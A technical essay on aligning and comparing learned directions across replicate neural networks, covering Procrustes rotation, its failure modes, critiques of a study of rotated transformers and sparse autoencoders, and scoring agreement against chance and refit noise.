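Replicates can also share some of their weights. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained a small transformer from one seed, copied its input and output weights into four replicates, and kept those weights frozen while the rest trained. Raw cosines between replicates are then meaningful for directions that the frozen weights write to or read from, though other directions can still rotate.

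Networks that start from the same pretrained weights also share coordinates, but further training can change those coordinates. McCann applied a sparse autoencoder trained at one point in a run to activations from another point. In the small transformer, between steps 30,000 and 58,000, the autoencoder explained 90–95% of the variance without alignment. In one layer of the language model Pythia-70m, between steps 3,000 and 143,000, the explained variance was −0.86, which is worse than always predicting the mean. A rotation raised it to 0.73. McCann warns that the Pythia result comes from a single pair of checkpoints.

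Networks with a common start can come to differ by more than a change of coordinates. In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an image model for ten epochs and compared its displacements, the differences between activations for two inputs, with those of the original. They refitted the alignment at every epoch, but in the deep layers the mean cosine between matching displacements still fell from 1.0 to 0.72. To check whether two fine-tuned networks still share coordinates, one can compare their activations on new inputs with and without a fitted rotation. If the rotation barely improves the match, raw cosines are probably safe to use.

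### Procrustes alignment step by step

Procrustes alignment finds the rotation or reflection Q that brings one network's activations as close as possible to the other's.

1. Run both networks on the same N inputs and record their activations at the chosen layer, keeping the inputs in the same order.
2. Subtract each network's mean activation. Call the results x₁, …, x_N for the first network and y₁, …, y_N for the second.
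3. Compute the cross-covariance M, the average of the matrices yᵢxᵢᵀ. Each entry gives the covariance between a unit in the second network and a unit in the first.
4. Take the singular value decomposition M = USVᵀ.
5. Set Q = UVᵀ, which discards the singular values.
6. Apply Q to inputs that played no part in the fit, using the means from step 2, and measure the error.

Expanding the squared error shows why this works. The average of ‖Qxᵢ − yᵢ‖² equals the total variance of the x's plus that of the y's minus 2·trace(QᵀM). The variances don't depend on Q, so the best Q maximises the trace. Substituting the decomposition turns the trace into the sum of the singular values, each multiplied by a diagonal entry of VᵀQᵀU. This matrix is orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1, and the trace is largest when Q = UVᵀ, which makes every diagonal entry 1.

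In the earlier two-unit example, the activations were (3, 2), (−1, −2), (1, 2) and (−3, −2), and the probe direction was (0.71, −0.71). Suppose a replicate has the same activations rotated by 90°, so that they are (−2, 3), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (2, −3). Its probe direction is (0.71, 0.71), so the raw cosine between the two probes is 0. Up to a constant factor, M has rows (−16, −16) and (20, 16). The procedure then gives a Q with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which is the 90° rotation and maps the first probe exactly onto the second.

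Without the centring in step 2, a difference in means can look like shared structure. Shang and colleagues put the means back after alignment and measured the offset between two models' activations for each input. The offsets were nearly parallel across inputs, with cosines averaging 0.87 to 0.96 depending on the types of model, and this was also true of untrained networks. The displacement cosines, in which the means cancel, were near zero for untrained networks.

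For step 6, a convenient score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the summed squared error divided by the summed squared length of the y's. If one network's activations are larger overall, one can also fit a common scale factor without affecting Q. Shang and colleagues fitted their alignments and all the preprocessing on only one set of 10,000 matched items, then scored the alignments on another 10,000.

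### Permutation, rotation or general linear map

Rotation is one of several families of maps. The table below compares them for a layer of 64 units.

| Map | What it can do | Free parameters | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0 | Refits, networks with shared coordinates |
| Permutation | Reorder units | 0, but 64! orderings | ReLU layers, after matching the units' scales |
| Rotation or reflection | Turn the space, keeping all distances and angles | 2,016 | Residual streams with normalisation |
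| General linear | Also stretch and shear | 4,096 | Layers that theory fixes only up to a linear map |

The choice of allowed transformations determines which differences between networks count as arbitrary. Klabunde and colleagues note that even rotation is too permissive for interpretable word embeddings. If one axis runs from "dark" to "bright", a rotated embedding no longer has an axis with that meaning.

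Fitting several families of maps to the same pair of networks can show how their representations differ. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) first correlates each coordinate of one model with the same coordinate of the other, then fits a Procrustes rotation. If the coordinates correlate poorly but the rotation fits well, the two models have similar geometry, but the information is spread differently over their units. A general linear map that does much better than a rotation on new inputs suggests that the networks stretch the space differently. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Csiszárik and colleagues that Procrustes aligned the later layers of differently initialised convolutional networks as accurately as a general linear map did. In the two Pythia-160M networks described earlier, the linear map did somewhat better than the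 rotation.

A rotation Q sends every direction v to Qv, but a general linear map A sends a mean difference v to Av and a probe w to A⁻ᵀw. Using the wrong rule can make matching directions appear to disagree. In the second planar example, applying the mean-difference rule to the probe would leave it 45° from its correct direction.

Inverting a fitted A can also be numerically unstable, because regression shrinks directions that it predicts poorly and the inverse magnifies them. It's easier to map the second network's probe u back to the first network, which needs no inverse. If y ≈ Ax, the probe's score is u·y ≈ (Aᵀu)·x, so its weight vector in the first network's coordinates is Aᵀu. PCs don't follow either rule when A stretches the space, so a cosine between PCs is meaningful only if the networks were aligned by a rotation.

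### How alignment can mislead

After centring, N inputs span at most N − 1 dimensions, so only 20 inputs provide no information about at least 45 of a layer's 64 dimensions. The singular value decomposition still returns a complete matrix Q, but it fills in those dimensions arbitrarily. This may affect probe directions more than most other directions, because probes often give large weights to dimensions with little variance.

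General linear maps have a worse problem, because they can usually fit any set of activations to any other perfectly if the layer has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. Kornblith and colleagues prove a related result. If invertible linear maps don't change a similarity score, the score must be the same for every representation whose activations on the inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as inputs.

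More inputs don't help determine Q if their activations occupy only a few dimensions. In McCann's small transformer, the input to the first layer is a token embedding plus a position code. With nine meaningful tokens and a six-dimensional position code, these activations span at most 15 of the 64 dimensions. When McCann aligned two checkpoints from a single run, Q's distance from the identity matrix was 10.4 at this site, the largest of any site. McCann concludes that the coordinates drifted most at the input. But the autoencoder explained at least 90% of the variance there without any rotation, which would be surprising after a large drift. A simpler explanation is that the data left most of Q undetermined. If Q kept ten dimensions in place and rotated the other 54 at random, its distance from the identity would be about √(128 − 20), which is also 10.4.

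Procrustes minimises squared distance, so high-variance directions affect the fit most. Suppose two networks have identical activations in three independent units, with variances of 100, 1 and 1. A map that wrongly swaps the last two units still explains 96% of the variance, even though it moves two of the three axes by 90°. A map can therefore fit well overall but still misalign low-variance directions. Kornblith and colleagues note that networks trained from different initialisations have similar large principal components, so overall fits will often look good.

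Whitening both sets of activations first gives every direction the same weight. Shang and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a two-dimensional representation that has lost one of two concepts. A model that adds up the two concepts' separate effects still appears to explain 99.1% of the variance, because the surviving concept accounts for nearly all of it. After whitening, the figure falls to 56.4%.

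However, whitening also magnifies directions that contain mostly noise, so researchers usually keep only some of the PCs, and the result depends on how many. For pairs of language models, Shang and colleagues' mean displacement cosine was 0.84 with 20 or 100 PCs and 0.73 with 500. For pairs of vision models, it was 0.69 with 20 PCs, 0.61 with 100 and 0.45 with 500. These models differ in architecture and training, so the values don't indicate what to expect from replicates. Undoing the whitening stretches the space, so a rotation between whitened activations isn't a rotation between the original ones, and the complete map can relate networks whose original geometries differ.

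**Flexible maps.** Shang and colleagues tested this with synthetic data so they could set the true agreement in advance. They generated pairs of whitened 64-dimensional representations with a shared correlation between 0.1 and 0.9, fitted four kinds of alignment on 50,000 points, and measured displacement cosines on separate points. The table shows some of the results, averaged over ten seeds.

| Preset correlation | Procrustes | Procrustes, then scaling each dimension | Full linear map |
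|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.093 | 0.131 | 0.151 |
| 0.3 | 0.295 | 0.361 | 0.399 |
| 0.5 | 0.496 | 0.553 | 0.588 |
| 0.9 | 0.899 | 0.904 | 0.907 |
| Mean error over all nine levels | −0.004 | +0.038 | +0.063 |

The fourth alignment, Procrustes with a common scale factor, gave the same scores as Procrustes alone. The full linear map overstated the correlation by 0.063 on average and by almost 0.1 when the preset value was 0.3 or 0.4.

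A more likely cause than overfitting is that regression shrinks the dimensions it can't predict. For example, if half the dimensions correlate at 0.8 and the other half at 0, the average is 0.4. A rotation keeps every dimension at full size, so it gives a cosine of about 0.4. Regression shrinks the half on which the networks disagree to zero, which raises the cosine between its predictions and the true activations to about 0.57. Overfitting is unlikely because there were 50,000 points for 64 dimensions and the scores came from new data.

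This test favours Procrustes, because whitening had already removed any difference that a rotation can't correct. When one network stretches the space relative to the other, Procrustes can understate agreement, as in the planar examples of the previous section. Reporting both fits, with their errors on new inputs, is safer than relying on one alone.

### Correlating scores instead of vectors

Directions from two networks can also be compared without alignment by running both networks on the same new inputs. For each input, a direction v in the first network gives the score v·x and a direction u in the second gives u·y, where x and y are the activations of the two layers. The correlation between the two lists of scores measures how similarly the two directions score the inputs, and it can be computed even when the layers have different widths.

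If Cₓ and C_y are the covariance matrices of the two networks' activations and C_yx is the cross-covariance, the correlation is

uᵀC_yx v / √(vᵀCₓv · uᵀC_y u).

The correlation's numerator uses the same matrix that Procrustes decomposes, but no alignment has to be fitted. For an unregularised probe or a readout direction, an invertible change of coordinates leaves the scores unchanged, so the correlation is unchanged too. For mean differences and PCs, only rotations, reflections and a common scaling preserve the correlation.

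The correlation between two directions' scores depends on how the activations vary, so it can't replace the cosine between the directions. In the two-unit example, the first PC and the class-mean difference have a cosine of 0.75, but their scores correlate at 0.98 because the layer's strongest direction of variation contributes to both. High variance can therefore inflate score correlations, much as it dominates a Procrustes fit.

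Two accurate supervised probes for the same variable must have similar scores because both follow that variable. If each correlates at 0.95 with the label, the correlation between them can't be lower than about 0.81, even if they use unrelated parts of their networks. Correlating the scores separately within each class, or after subtracting the part that the label predicts, removes this shared component. If the remaining scores still correlate, the probes have something in common beyond the label.

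### McCann's study of rotated transformers

McCann's preprint directly tests whether a rotation can put replicate transformers into common coordinates. The small model has two layers, a residual stream of width 64 and 104,448 parameters. Its task, called Dyck-3, is to read sequences of three kinds of bracket and output, at each position, the current token, the number of brackets still open and whether the sequence has been valid so far.

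McCann used two groups of five networks. Networks in the first group shared the frozen input and output weights described above, while each network in the second trained independently. McCann also used nine seeds of Pythia-70m, which has six layers and a residual stream of width 512. These seeds come from the PolyPythias suite of van der Wal (2025), which provides nine new seeds for each of five model sizes.

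The main test applies a sparse autoencoder trained on one network to another network's activations on the same inputs, first directly and then after a Procrustes rotation. Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the mean. The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The values below follow from the reported distances by the formula in the next subsection.

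| | Dyck-3, shared weights | Dyck-3, independent | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance before rotation | Below 0 at all internal sites | −1.53 to −0.58 | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| Explained variance after rotation | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.965 to 0.987 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Distance of Q from the identity | 9.4 to 10.7 | 10.80 to 11.25 | 31.99 on average |
| Trace of Q implied by that distance | 7 to 20 | 0.7 to 5.7 | 0.3 on average |

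This is good evidence that raw coordinates don't carry over between replicates, and that a rotation removes an important part of the mismatch. The result for independently trained networks also shows that the recovery doesn't depend on shared weights. McCann seems to have fitted and scored each rotation on the same batch, but that batch had far more token positions than dimensions, so this probably had little effect on the scores.

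The explained variance after rotation is limited evidence that the rotation matches activations input by input. In the small transformer, the autoencoder also explained 94–98% of the variance of random Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. The rotated activations may score well just because their overall spread is right. Aligning the main principal components could achieve that without bringing each input's activation close to its counterpart. McCann doesn't report the distance between Qx and y on new inputs, which would measure the match directly.

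Another of McCann's tests does depend on individual inputs, because it runs both networks' activations through the same autoencoder and correlates each feature's values across token positions. In the small transformers with shared weights, the average correlations at different sites ranged from 0.03 to 0.51 before rotation and from 0.27 to 0.74 after it. Comparing a network with itself gave 0.96 to 1.00. In Pythia, the averages ranged from 0.009 to 0.075 before rotation and from 0.25 to 0.44 after it. After rotation, 15–51% of Pythia's features correlated above 0.5, depending on the site.

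McCann concludes that rotation accounts for most of the difference between replicates. The feature correlations support a weaker claim, since a correlation of 0.44 corresponds to only about 19% shared variance. Small errors in an activation can switch a sparse feature on or off, which may lower these correlations even if the geometry matches well. Most of the features found in one network still don't respond to the same inputs in another after rotation.

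The weights matched less well than the activations. McCann searched for the best combination of rotations, reorderings and rescalings to match the small transformers' weights, but the mean squared difference in the worst-matching weight matrix was still 0.26 to 0.30, far above the threshold of 0.001 set in advance. The effects of removing each of ten components from one network correlated with the effects in another at only 0.52 to 0.69. Even with shared input and output weights and nearly the same outputs, these networks distribute computation differently across their components.

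### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a network's activations to change its behaviour. McCann built steering vectors from differences of means in one small transformer and applied them without rotation to the four replicates with shared weights.

- A vector that shifts the predicted depth worked about equally well in the other networks. The frozen output weights fix the direction for depth.
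- A vector that stops the network from marking a sequence as invalid needed about four times the dose.
- A vector that amplifies the signal for closing brackets had no effect on its own network at a strength of 0.5, but lowered the other networks' accuracy by 0.183. At a strength of 1, its effect on them was 8.43 times as large as on its own network.

The three vectors for Pythia-70m concerned sentiment, names and the size of numbers. They changed the outputs of networks trained from other seeds 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the outputs of the network they came from.

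McCann calls the closing-bracket and Pythia results "inverted" transfer and predicts this outcome for any direction that the replicates' coordinates don't share. But a random rotation would make a vector nearly perpendicular to its counterpart, with no tendency to point the opposite way. The Pythia results can't show a reversal because the change in outputs was measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. In the closing-bracket example at a strength of 0.5, the original effect was zero, so there was no sign to reverse. A simpler explanation is that the vector is an arbitrary direction in the other network, and pushing activations in an unusual direction disrupts the output. Adding random vectors of the same length would test this.

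According to the preprint's abstract, steering vectors transfer after a Procrustes rotation, but the experiments apply them only without rotation. In a post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann lists better steering after rotation as a prediction. The experiments therefore show that unrotated mean-difference vectors often fail to transfer, but not that rotation fixes this.

### Is the rotation uniformly random?

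McCann's boldest claim is that Q is a uniformly random rotation, and the post asks readers to scrutinise it. One piece of evidence is the distance of Q from the identity matrix I, which satisfies

‖Q − I‖² = 2d − 2·trace(Q).

For Pythia, √(2d) is 32.00 and the mean distance was 31.99, so the trace is close to zero. The trace divided by d is the average cosine between a direction and its rotated copy, so a trace near zero means raw cosines average about zero. Many highly structured rotations also have this property. For example, shifting every coordinate by one place, with the last becoming the first, gives a trace of exactly 0 and a distance of exactly 32.

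McCann also compared the eigenvalues of Q with those of simulated random rotations and detected no difference. The shift would pass this test too, because its eigenvalues are evenly spaced around the unit circle and those of a large random rotation are almost evenly spaced. McCann ruled out a simple reordering by showing that Q was not close to any permutation. But the same shift along another set of perpendicular axes would have the same trace and eigenvalues without being close to a permutation.

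All 56 comparisons gave p-values of about 1, whereas a well-calibrated test would spread them between 0 and 1. The test assumes independent values, but the eigenvalues of a random rotation tend to be spaced more evenly than independent values would be. The comparisons are also not independent of each other, because they involve only eight pairs of networks at seven sites each, and every pair includes the same seed.

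The rotations in the small transformers were clearly not uniformly random. Their traces were 7 to 20, whereas the trace of a uniformly random rotation has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. The post attributes the high traces to the shared input and output weights, which is reasonable. The independent networks also had traces too high for uniformly random rotations, up to 5.7, perhaps because they still shared the fixed six-dimensional position code.

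Random initialisation makes a nearly uniform rotation plausible in Pythia. But even an exactly uniform Q wouldn't show that two networks had learned the same thing, because Procrustes would also return a uniform Q for two sets of unrelated random activations. Evidence of agreement has to come from how well Q aligns the networks' activations on new inputs.

### The puzzle of the matching decoders

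McCann's result is hard to reconcile with the rest. It comes from training a separate autoencoder on each Pythia network and matching the autoencoders' decoder columns by cosine similarity, without any rotation. At intermediate layers, at least 99% of the columns had a match above 0.5, and the best matches averaged 0.91 to 0.93. The average in the small transformers was 0.89.

Both halves of an autoencoder work in the coordinates of the network it was trained on. If the second network's activations are a rotated copy of the first's, its autoencoder must rebuild the rotated activations, so its decoder columns should be rotated too. Raw cosines should then be close to chance, about 0.16 for the best match among 4,096 columns in 512 dimensions. McCann's explanation, that the decoders line up while the encoders read from rotated coordinates, doesn't account for why the rotation would affect only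 the encoder.

The match is also much better than other researchers have found within a single network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the autoencoder seed, and found that they shared just 30% of their features. Their autoencoders were much larger, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but one would expect autoencoders trained on different networks to agree less than autoencoders retrained on the same network.

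A shared initialisation could explain the result. If all of McCann's autoencoders started with the same random decoder columns and training moved each column only a little, the columns would match no matter how much the networks differed. Good reconstruction wouldn't rule this out. In a synthetic experiment in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), trained autoencoders explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the true features. The paper also compares fully trained autoencoders with a baseline whose decoders are kept near their random starting values.

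McCann doesn't say whether the autoencoders shared an initialisation, but comparing the order of their decoder columns would be an easy way to check. If they did, column 17 of one decoder would usually match column 17 of the other, whereas with independent initialisations the matching column could be anywhere in the dictionary. Retraining the autoencoders from different random values would also show whether cosines of 0.9 persist.

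## Scoring agreement and reaching a verdict

Comparing a direction across two aligned replicates gives an agreement score, say 0.40. Whether 0.40 is high depends on which score was used, what unrelated directions would give, and how noisy the fit of each direction is.

### Cosines and signs

The simplest score is the cosine, which is v·u for unit vectors v and u in shared coordinates. A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of 18°, 0.40 to 66°, and 0.15 to 81°.

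The sign of a PC is arbitrary, so PCs should be scored by the absolute value |v·u|. The other kinds of direction have meaningful signs. A probe's positive scores predict higher values of its variable, and a sparse autoencoder adds its decoder columns only in positive amounts. For these, a cosine of −0.9 means that the two networks' directions are nearly opposite, and taking the absolute value would make this look like agreement.

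Klabunde and colleagues note that the usual way to score a group of networks is to average over all pairs. Ten replicates make 45 pairs, and very different patterns can have the same average. If four networks share exactly the same direction and the other six have unrelated ones, 6 of the 45 pairs have a cosine of 1 and the mean is about 0.13. The mean is the same if every pair has a cosine of about 0.13, so it's worth looking at all 45 values before averaging them.

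When the pairwise cosines are all close to some value c, each direction can be read as √c·t + √(1 − c)·e, where t is an axis shared by all the networks and e is a random part specific to each network. The shared axis then accounts for a fraction c of each direction's squared length.

### Principal angles between subspaces

Cosines between single vectors don't show whether two subspaces agree. Suppose one network's first two principal components are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and another's are (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, −0.71, 0). Every cosine between a component of one network and a component of the other is 0.71 in absolute value, but both pairs span the same plane.

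Principal angles measure how far apart two subspaces are. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest such angle among vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. If the columns of U and U′ are orthonormal bases for two m-dimensional subspaces, the singular values of UᵀU′ are the cosines of the principal angles. In the example above, both singular values are 1, so both angles are zero.

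Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, sum the squared cosines of the angles. The sum ranges from 0 to m, and dividing it by m gives the fraction of one subspace that lies inside the other. For two planes, a fraction of 0.5 could mean either that they share one axis and are perpendicular in the other, or that both angles are 45°, so the individual angles are worth reporting too.

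For two random m-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, the sum of squared cosines averages m²/d, so the fraction expected by chance is m/d. In a 64-dimensional layer, this is 0.08 for five-dimensional subspaces (with a standard deviation of about 0.02) and 0.50 for 32-dimensional ones. Yamagiwa and colleagues derived a normal approximation to the full distribution and compared it with the weights of GPT-2's attention heads, which move information between positions. Even the type of pairing closest to random had a visibly different spread from the one the formula predicts, so they advise caution in using it for significance tests on real weights.

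### Weighting by the covariance

The plain cosine counts every dimension equally, including those in which the activations hardly vary. A probe's weights in such dimensions have little effect on its scores, so they can be mostly noise. The Mahalanobis cosine reduces their influence by including the covariance matrix Σ of the activations:

cos_Σ(v, u) = vᵀΣu / √(vᵀΣv · uᵀΣu).

The weighted cosine is the score correlation from the previous section, applied within one network. It can be higher than the plain cosine, as it was for the first PC and the class-mean difference in the two-unit example. It can also be lower. For that example's probe (1, −1) and readout (3, −2), the plain cosine is 0.98 and the weighted cosine is 0.83.

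The best evidence for the weighted version comes from Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on one layer of the language model Llama-3.3-70B to tell true statements from false ones. The datasets covered facts, definitions, logic, fiction, ethics and several kinds of lying. They tested each probe on the other datasets and measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The weighted cosine between a probe and the one trained on the test dataset predicted this transfer with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the plain cosine.

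Most of the plain cosines were near zero whether or not the probes transferred. A probe trained on definitions reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts, while one trained on sycophantic lying (changing an answer to match the user's opinion) reached only 0.60 on definitions. The plain cosines were probably poor indicators of transfer because the activations varied in fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192, so thousands of nearly unused dimensions added noise. In simulations with five data distributions, R² was at least 0.957 for the weighted cosine and at most 0.553 for the plain one.

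All of these probes came from the same network, so the study doesn't show how much probes vary between seeds. But noise in unused dimensions would lower the plain cosine between replicates in the same way.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, found the same pattern in two smaller models, at other layers, and for gender and general text classification. The weighted cosine's R² was above 0.93 in every condition, while the plain cosine's was as low as 0.06. On the original truthfulness data, with a different split, the plain cosine's R² was 0.44. Estimating Σ from each dimension's variance alone reduced the weighted cosine's R² for general text classification from 0.936 to 0.002, so the covariances between dimensions are essential.

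They also explain why the relationship is so close. Let s be the distance between the two class means along a probe, in units of the within-class standard deviation, and let z be the largest value of s that any direction achieves on the test data. If the classes are equally common and the scores within each class are normally distributed, then

AUROC = Φ(s/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The weighted cosine with the best direction is

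(s/z) · √((1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4)).

On a given dataset, z is fixed, so both quantities depend only on s. Both flatten as s grows, and plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line.

This makes the R² of 0.98 less surprising, and it also limits what the weighted cosine can show about stability. Two probes that separate the classes equally well have the same weighted cosine with the best direction, even if their weights are quite different. With s = 2 and z = 4, for example, the AUROC is 0.92 and the weighted cosine is 0.79. Using only the covariance within classes gives s/z = 0.50, so much of the 0.79 arises because both directions separate the classes. A high weighted cosine between replicates is good evidence that one network's probe would work in the other after alignment, but weaker evidence that the two probes have the same weights.

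The straight line also depends on conditions that may not hold in small networks. R² fell to 0.79 when the reference directions were class-mean differences instead of logistic-regression probes. In synthetic data with z between 0.1 and 2, each dataset had its own slope, and R² across all of them was 0.67. The language models' estimated z values were all above 20, but the Llama-3.3-70B estimates used fewer examples than the layer has dimensions, which makes classes look better separated than they are. In a layer of 64 units with thousands of examples, z could easily be 2 or 3.

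Reporting both the plain and the weighted cosine helps separate two kinds of disagreement. If the weighted cosine is high and the plain one is low, the directions differ mainly along dimensions where the activations barely vary. If both are low, the directions score the inputs differently.

### What chance produces

The cosine of two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.125 for d = 64. Its average absolute value is then about 0.10, so the baseline should be higher for PCs than for probes.

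These figures assume that every direction is equally likely. Activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others, and class-mean differences and PCs tend to lie along the high-variance ones. One measure of the effective number of dimensions is (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. It equals d if all the eigenvalues are equal and 1 if only one is nonzero. If the activations have about five effective dimensions, the cosine between two random directions confined to them has a standard deviation of about 0.45 and an average absolute value of about 0.38, so a cosine of 0.40 would be unremarkable even if the layer has 64 units.

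Searching for the best match raises the chance level further. The best cosine between one decoder column and 512 random candidates in 64 dimensions will be about 0.38, compared with about 0.16 for the 4,096 candidates in 512 dimensions discussed earlier. Reporting the highest score among all pairs of layers creates the same problem. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that taking the best of M comparisons can raise the expected score by an amount on the order of σ√(log M), where σ reflects the spread of the individual chance scores.

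Their paper also shows how too few inputs make unrelated layers look similar. Suppose two unrelated layers have 64 dimensions each, whitened so that every dimension has variance 1. With n inputs, the squared entries of their cross-covariance matrix add up to 64²/(n − 1) on average. This is about 21 with 200 inputs and 0.4 with 10,000, compared with 64 for two identical layers.

Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level by randomly changing which input in one network is paired with which input in the other, recomputing the score, and repeating many times. They count an observed score only if it exceeds a high percentile of the shuffled scores. If the reported score is a maximum over layers, they also take the maximum in each shuffle. When they applied this test to earlier evidence that vision and language models converge as they grow, the convergence largely disappeared for measures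 of global similarity, but agreement about which inputs are near neighbours remained.

For directions, the shuffle has to come before the alignment, because the alignment can create agreement. Suppose two networks each have two hidden units with variances of 100 and 1. If the inputs are paired at random, the cross-covariance is noise, but its largest entry will usually be between the two high-variance units. Procrustes then maps one network's first PC almost onto the other's, with a random sign and an absolute cosine that is usually above 0.9. A dominant PC can therefore look canonical even when the alignment contains no information about how the networks correspond. Correlating the two PCs' scores on new, correctly paired inputs avoids this.

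### Untrained networks and shuffled labels

Agreement well above chance may not come from training. A layer with random weights can preserve much of the geometry of its inputs, so two untrained networks may have similar activations after alignment. Probes for any property that is easy to read from the inputs could then point in similar directions in both networks. Running the whole analysis on untrained replicates shows how much agreement the architecture and data produce without training.

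*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows why this control is needed, though it measured accuracy rather than agreement. The paper trained sentiment probes on each layer of the language model BERT and on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained network beat random guessing by a large margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than the random copies only on the middle layers.

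The p-value in these tests is

p = (1 + number of control scores at least as high as the observed score) / (B + 1),

where B is the number of controls. With 20 controls the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099. To test the agreement among ten replicates this way, each control would be a set of ten untrained networks. These sets cost little because nobody has to train them.

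Another control is to refit the probes on shuffled labels. If each network gets its own shuffled labels, the probes should agree only by chance. If both networks get the same shuffled labels, the probes may agree well because the aligned activations are similar and the target is identical. This second version shows how much agreement an arbitrary target would produce. If probes for truthfulness agree no better across networks than probes for these random labels do, their agreement reflects a general match between the layers rather than anything specific to truthfulness.

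### The refit ceiling

Low agreement between networks can also come from noisy fits. Let t be the direction that a probe would find in one network with unlimited data. With a finite sample the fit returns

v = r·t + √(1 − r²)·e,

where r is the cosine between v and t, and e is a random unit vector perpendicular to t. If two refits have independent errors, the terms involving e average to zero, and the expected cosine between the refits is r². Call this the refit agreement R.

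A second network has its own underlying direction t′ and refit agreement R′. The expected cosine between the fitted directions is r·r′·(t·t′), and since r = √R and r′ = √R′,

observed agreement ≈ true agreement × √(R·R′).

Even if two networks have identical underlying directions, their observed agreement can't be expected to exceed the refit ceiling, √(R·R′), where R and R′ are the agreement between refits within each network. The corrected agreement is the observed agreement divided by this ceiling. If refits agree at 0.80 in both networks and the observed agreement between networks is 0.40, the corrected agreement is 0.40/0.80 = 0.50. Psychologists use the same method, called the correction for attenuation, when they correlate the results of unreliable tests.

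The formula assumes independent errors, and several common designs violate this assumption. Refitting a least-squares probe on the same examples with a new optimiser seed gives an R close to 1 but does not measure sampling error. Fitting both networks' probes on the same examples can also inflate the agreement between networks, because a few mislabelled examples can pull both probes the same way. It is better to fit one network's probe on half of the examples and the other's on the remaining half, and to measure R between halves of the same size.

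Alignment errors lower the agreement between networks without affecting the refits, so the corrected value may still be too low. To estimate the effect of these errors, one can fit the alignment from network A to network B on half of the inputs and the alignment from B back to A on the other half. Without alignment error, a direction mapped from A to B and back would return unchanged. If the cosine between the original and returned directions is 0.90, alignment error has multiplied the agreement between networks by about √0.90, or 0.95.

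The correction can't remove systematic bias. A strong ridge penalty pulls every refit towards high-variance directions, so the refits may agree closely on a direction that the data alone would not produce. The correction is also unreliable when R is small. If R is 0.10 in both networks, an error of 0.03 in the observed agreement becomes 0.30 after correction, so the only safe conclusion is that the fit is too noisy.

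### A hypothetical audit

This example uses invented numbers to show how the scores fit together. A researcher trains ten replicates with a 64-dimensional layer, aligns them by rotation, and compares three directions across all 45 pairs.

| Direction | Refit agreement | Mean agreement between networks | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First PC | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Probe | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
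| Readout | No refit noise | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The first principal component appears canonical, provided its agreement is much lower when the researcher shuffles the inputs before alignment. Without that check, one very large variance could explain the agreement of 0.95.

The probe's agreement of 0.40 would be misleading without the refits, because noise accounts for some of the disagreement. But a corrected cosine of 0.50 is still an angle of 60°, so the underlying directions differ too. The network may contain several directions that predict the variable, with each probe finding a different mixture of them. In the truthfulness study, Ying and colleagues repeatedly fitted a probe, removed its direction from the activations and fitted another. The first five directions were perpendicular to one another, and each classified statements well across the datasets. The researcher could do the same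 in each replicate and compare the subspaces that the probes span.

The readout's mean cosine of 0.15 is far above chance but still shows weak agreement. For random directions in 64 dimensions, the mean of 45 cosines has a standard deviation of 0.125/√45, or about 0.019, so 0.15 is about eight standard deviations above zero. Yet the typical angle between two readouts is 81°, and one network's readout accounts for only about 2% of the squared length of another's. With fifty networks, which make 1,225 pairs, even a mean of 0.02 would be more than five standard deviations above zero.

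How far a mean of 0.15 stands out from chance also depends on the baseline. If the readouts are confined to five effective dimensions, the standard deviation of the mean is about 0.067, so 0.15 is only about 2.2 standard deviations above zero.

The readouts' weighted cosine would probably be much higher than 0.15, because a readout's scores are the network's own outputs, and replicates that have learned the task well produce similar outputs. A low plain cosine would then mean that the readouts differ mainly in directions along which the activations barely vary, or that the networks stretch the space differently, which a rotation can't correct.

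### Counting networks instead of pairs

Ten networks give 45 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because each network appears in nine of them. Suppose nine networks have the same direction and the tenth has an unrelated one. The 36 pairs among the nine then have a cosine of 1, and the nine pairs that include the tenth have a cosine near 0, so a single unusual network lowers the mean from 1 to about 0.80.

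Treating the pairs as independent would give a standard error of about 0.06 for this mean. A jackknife, which leaves out one network at a time along with all its pairs, gives 0.20. Leaving out the unusual network raises the mean to 1.00, while leaving out any other lowers it to 0.78. The uncertainty is large because ten networks are too few to tell whether unusual ones make up 2% or 30% of all training runs.

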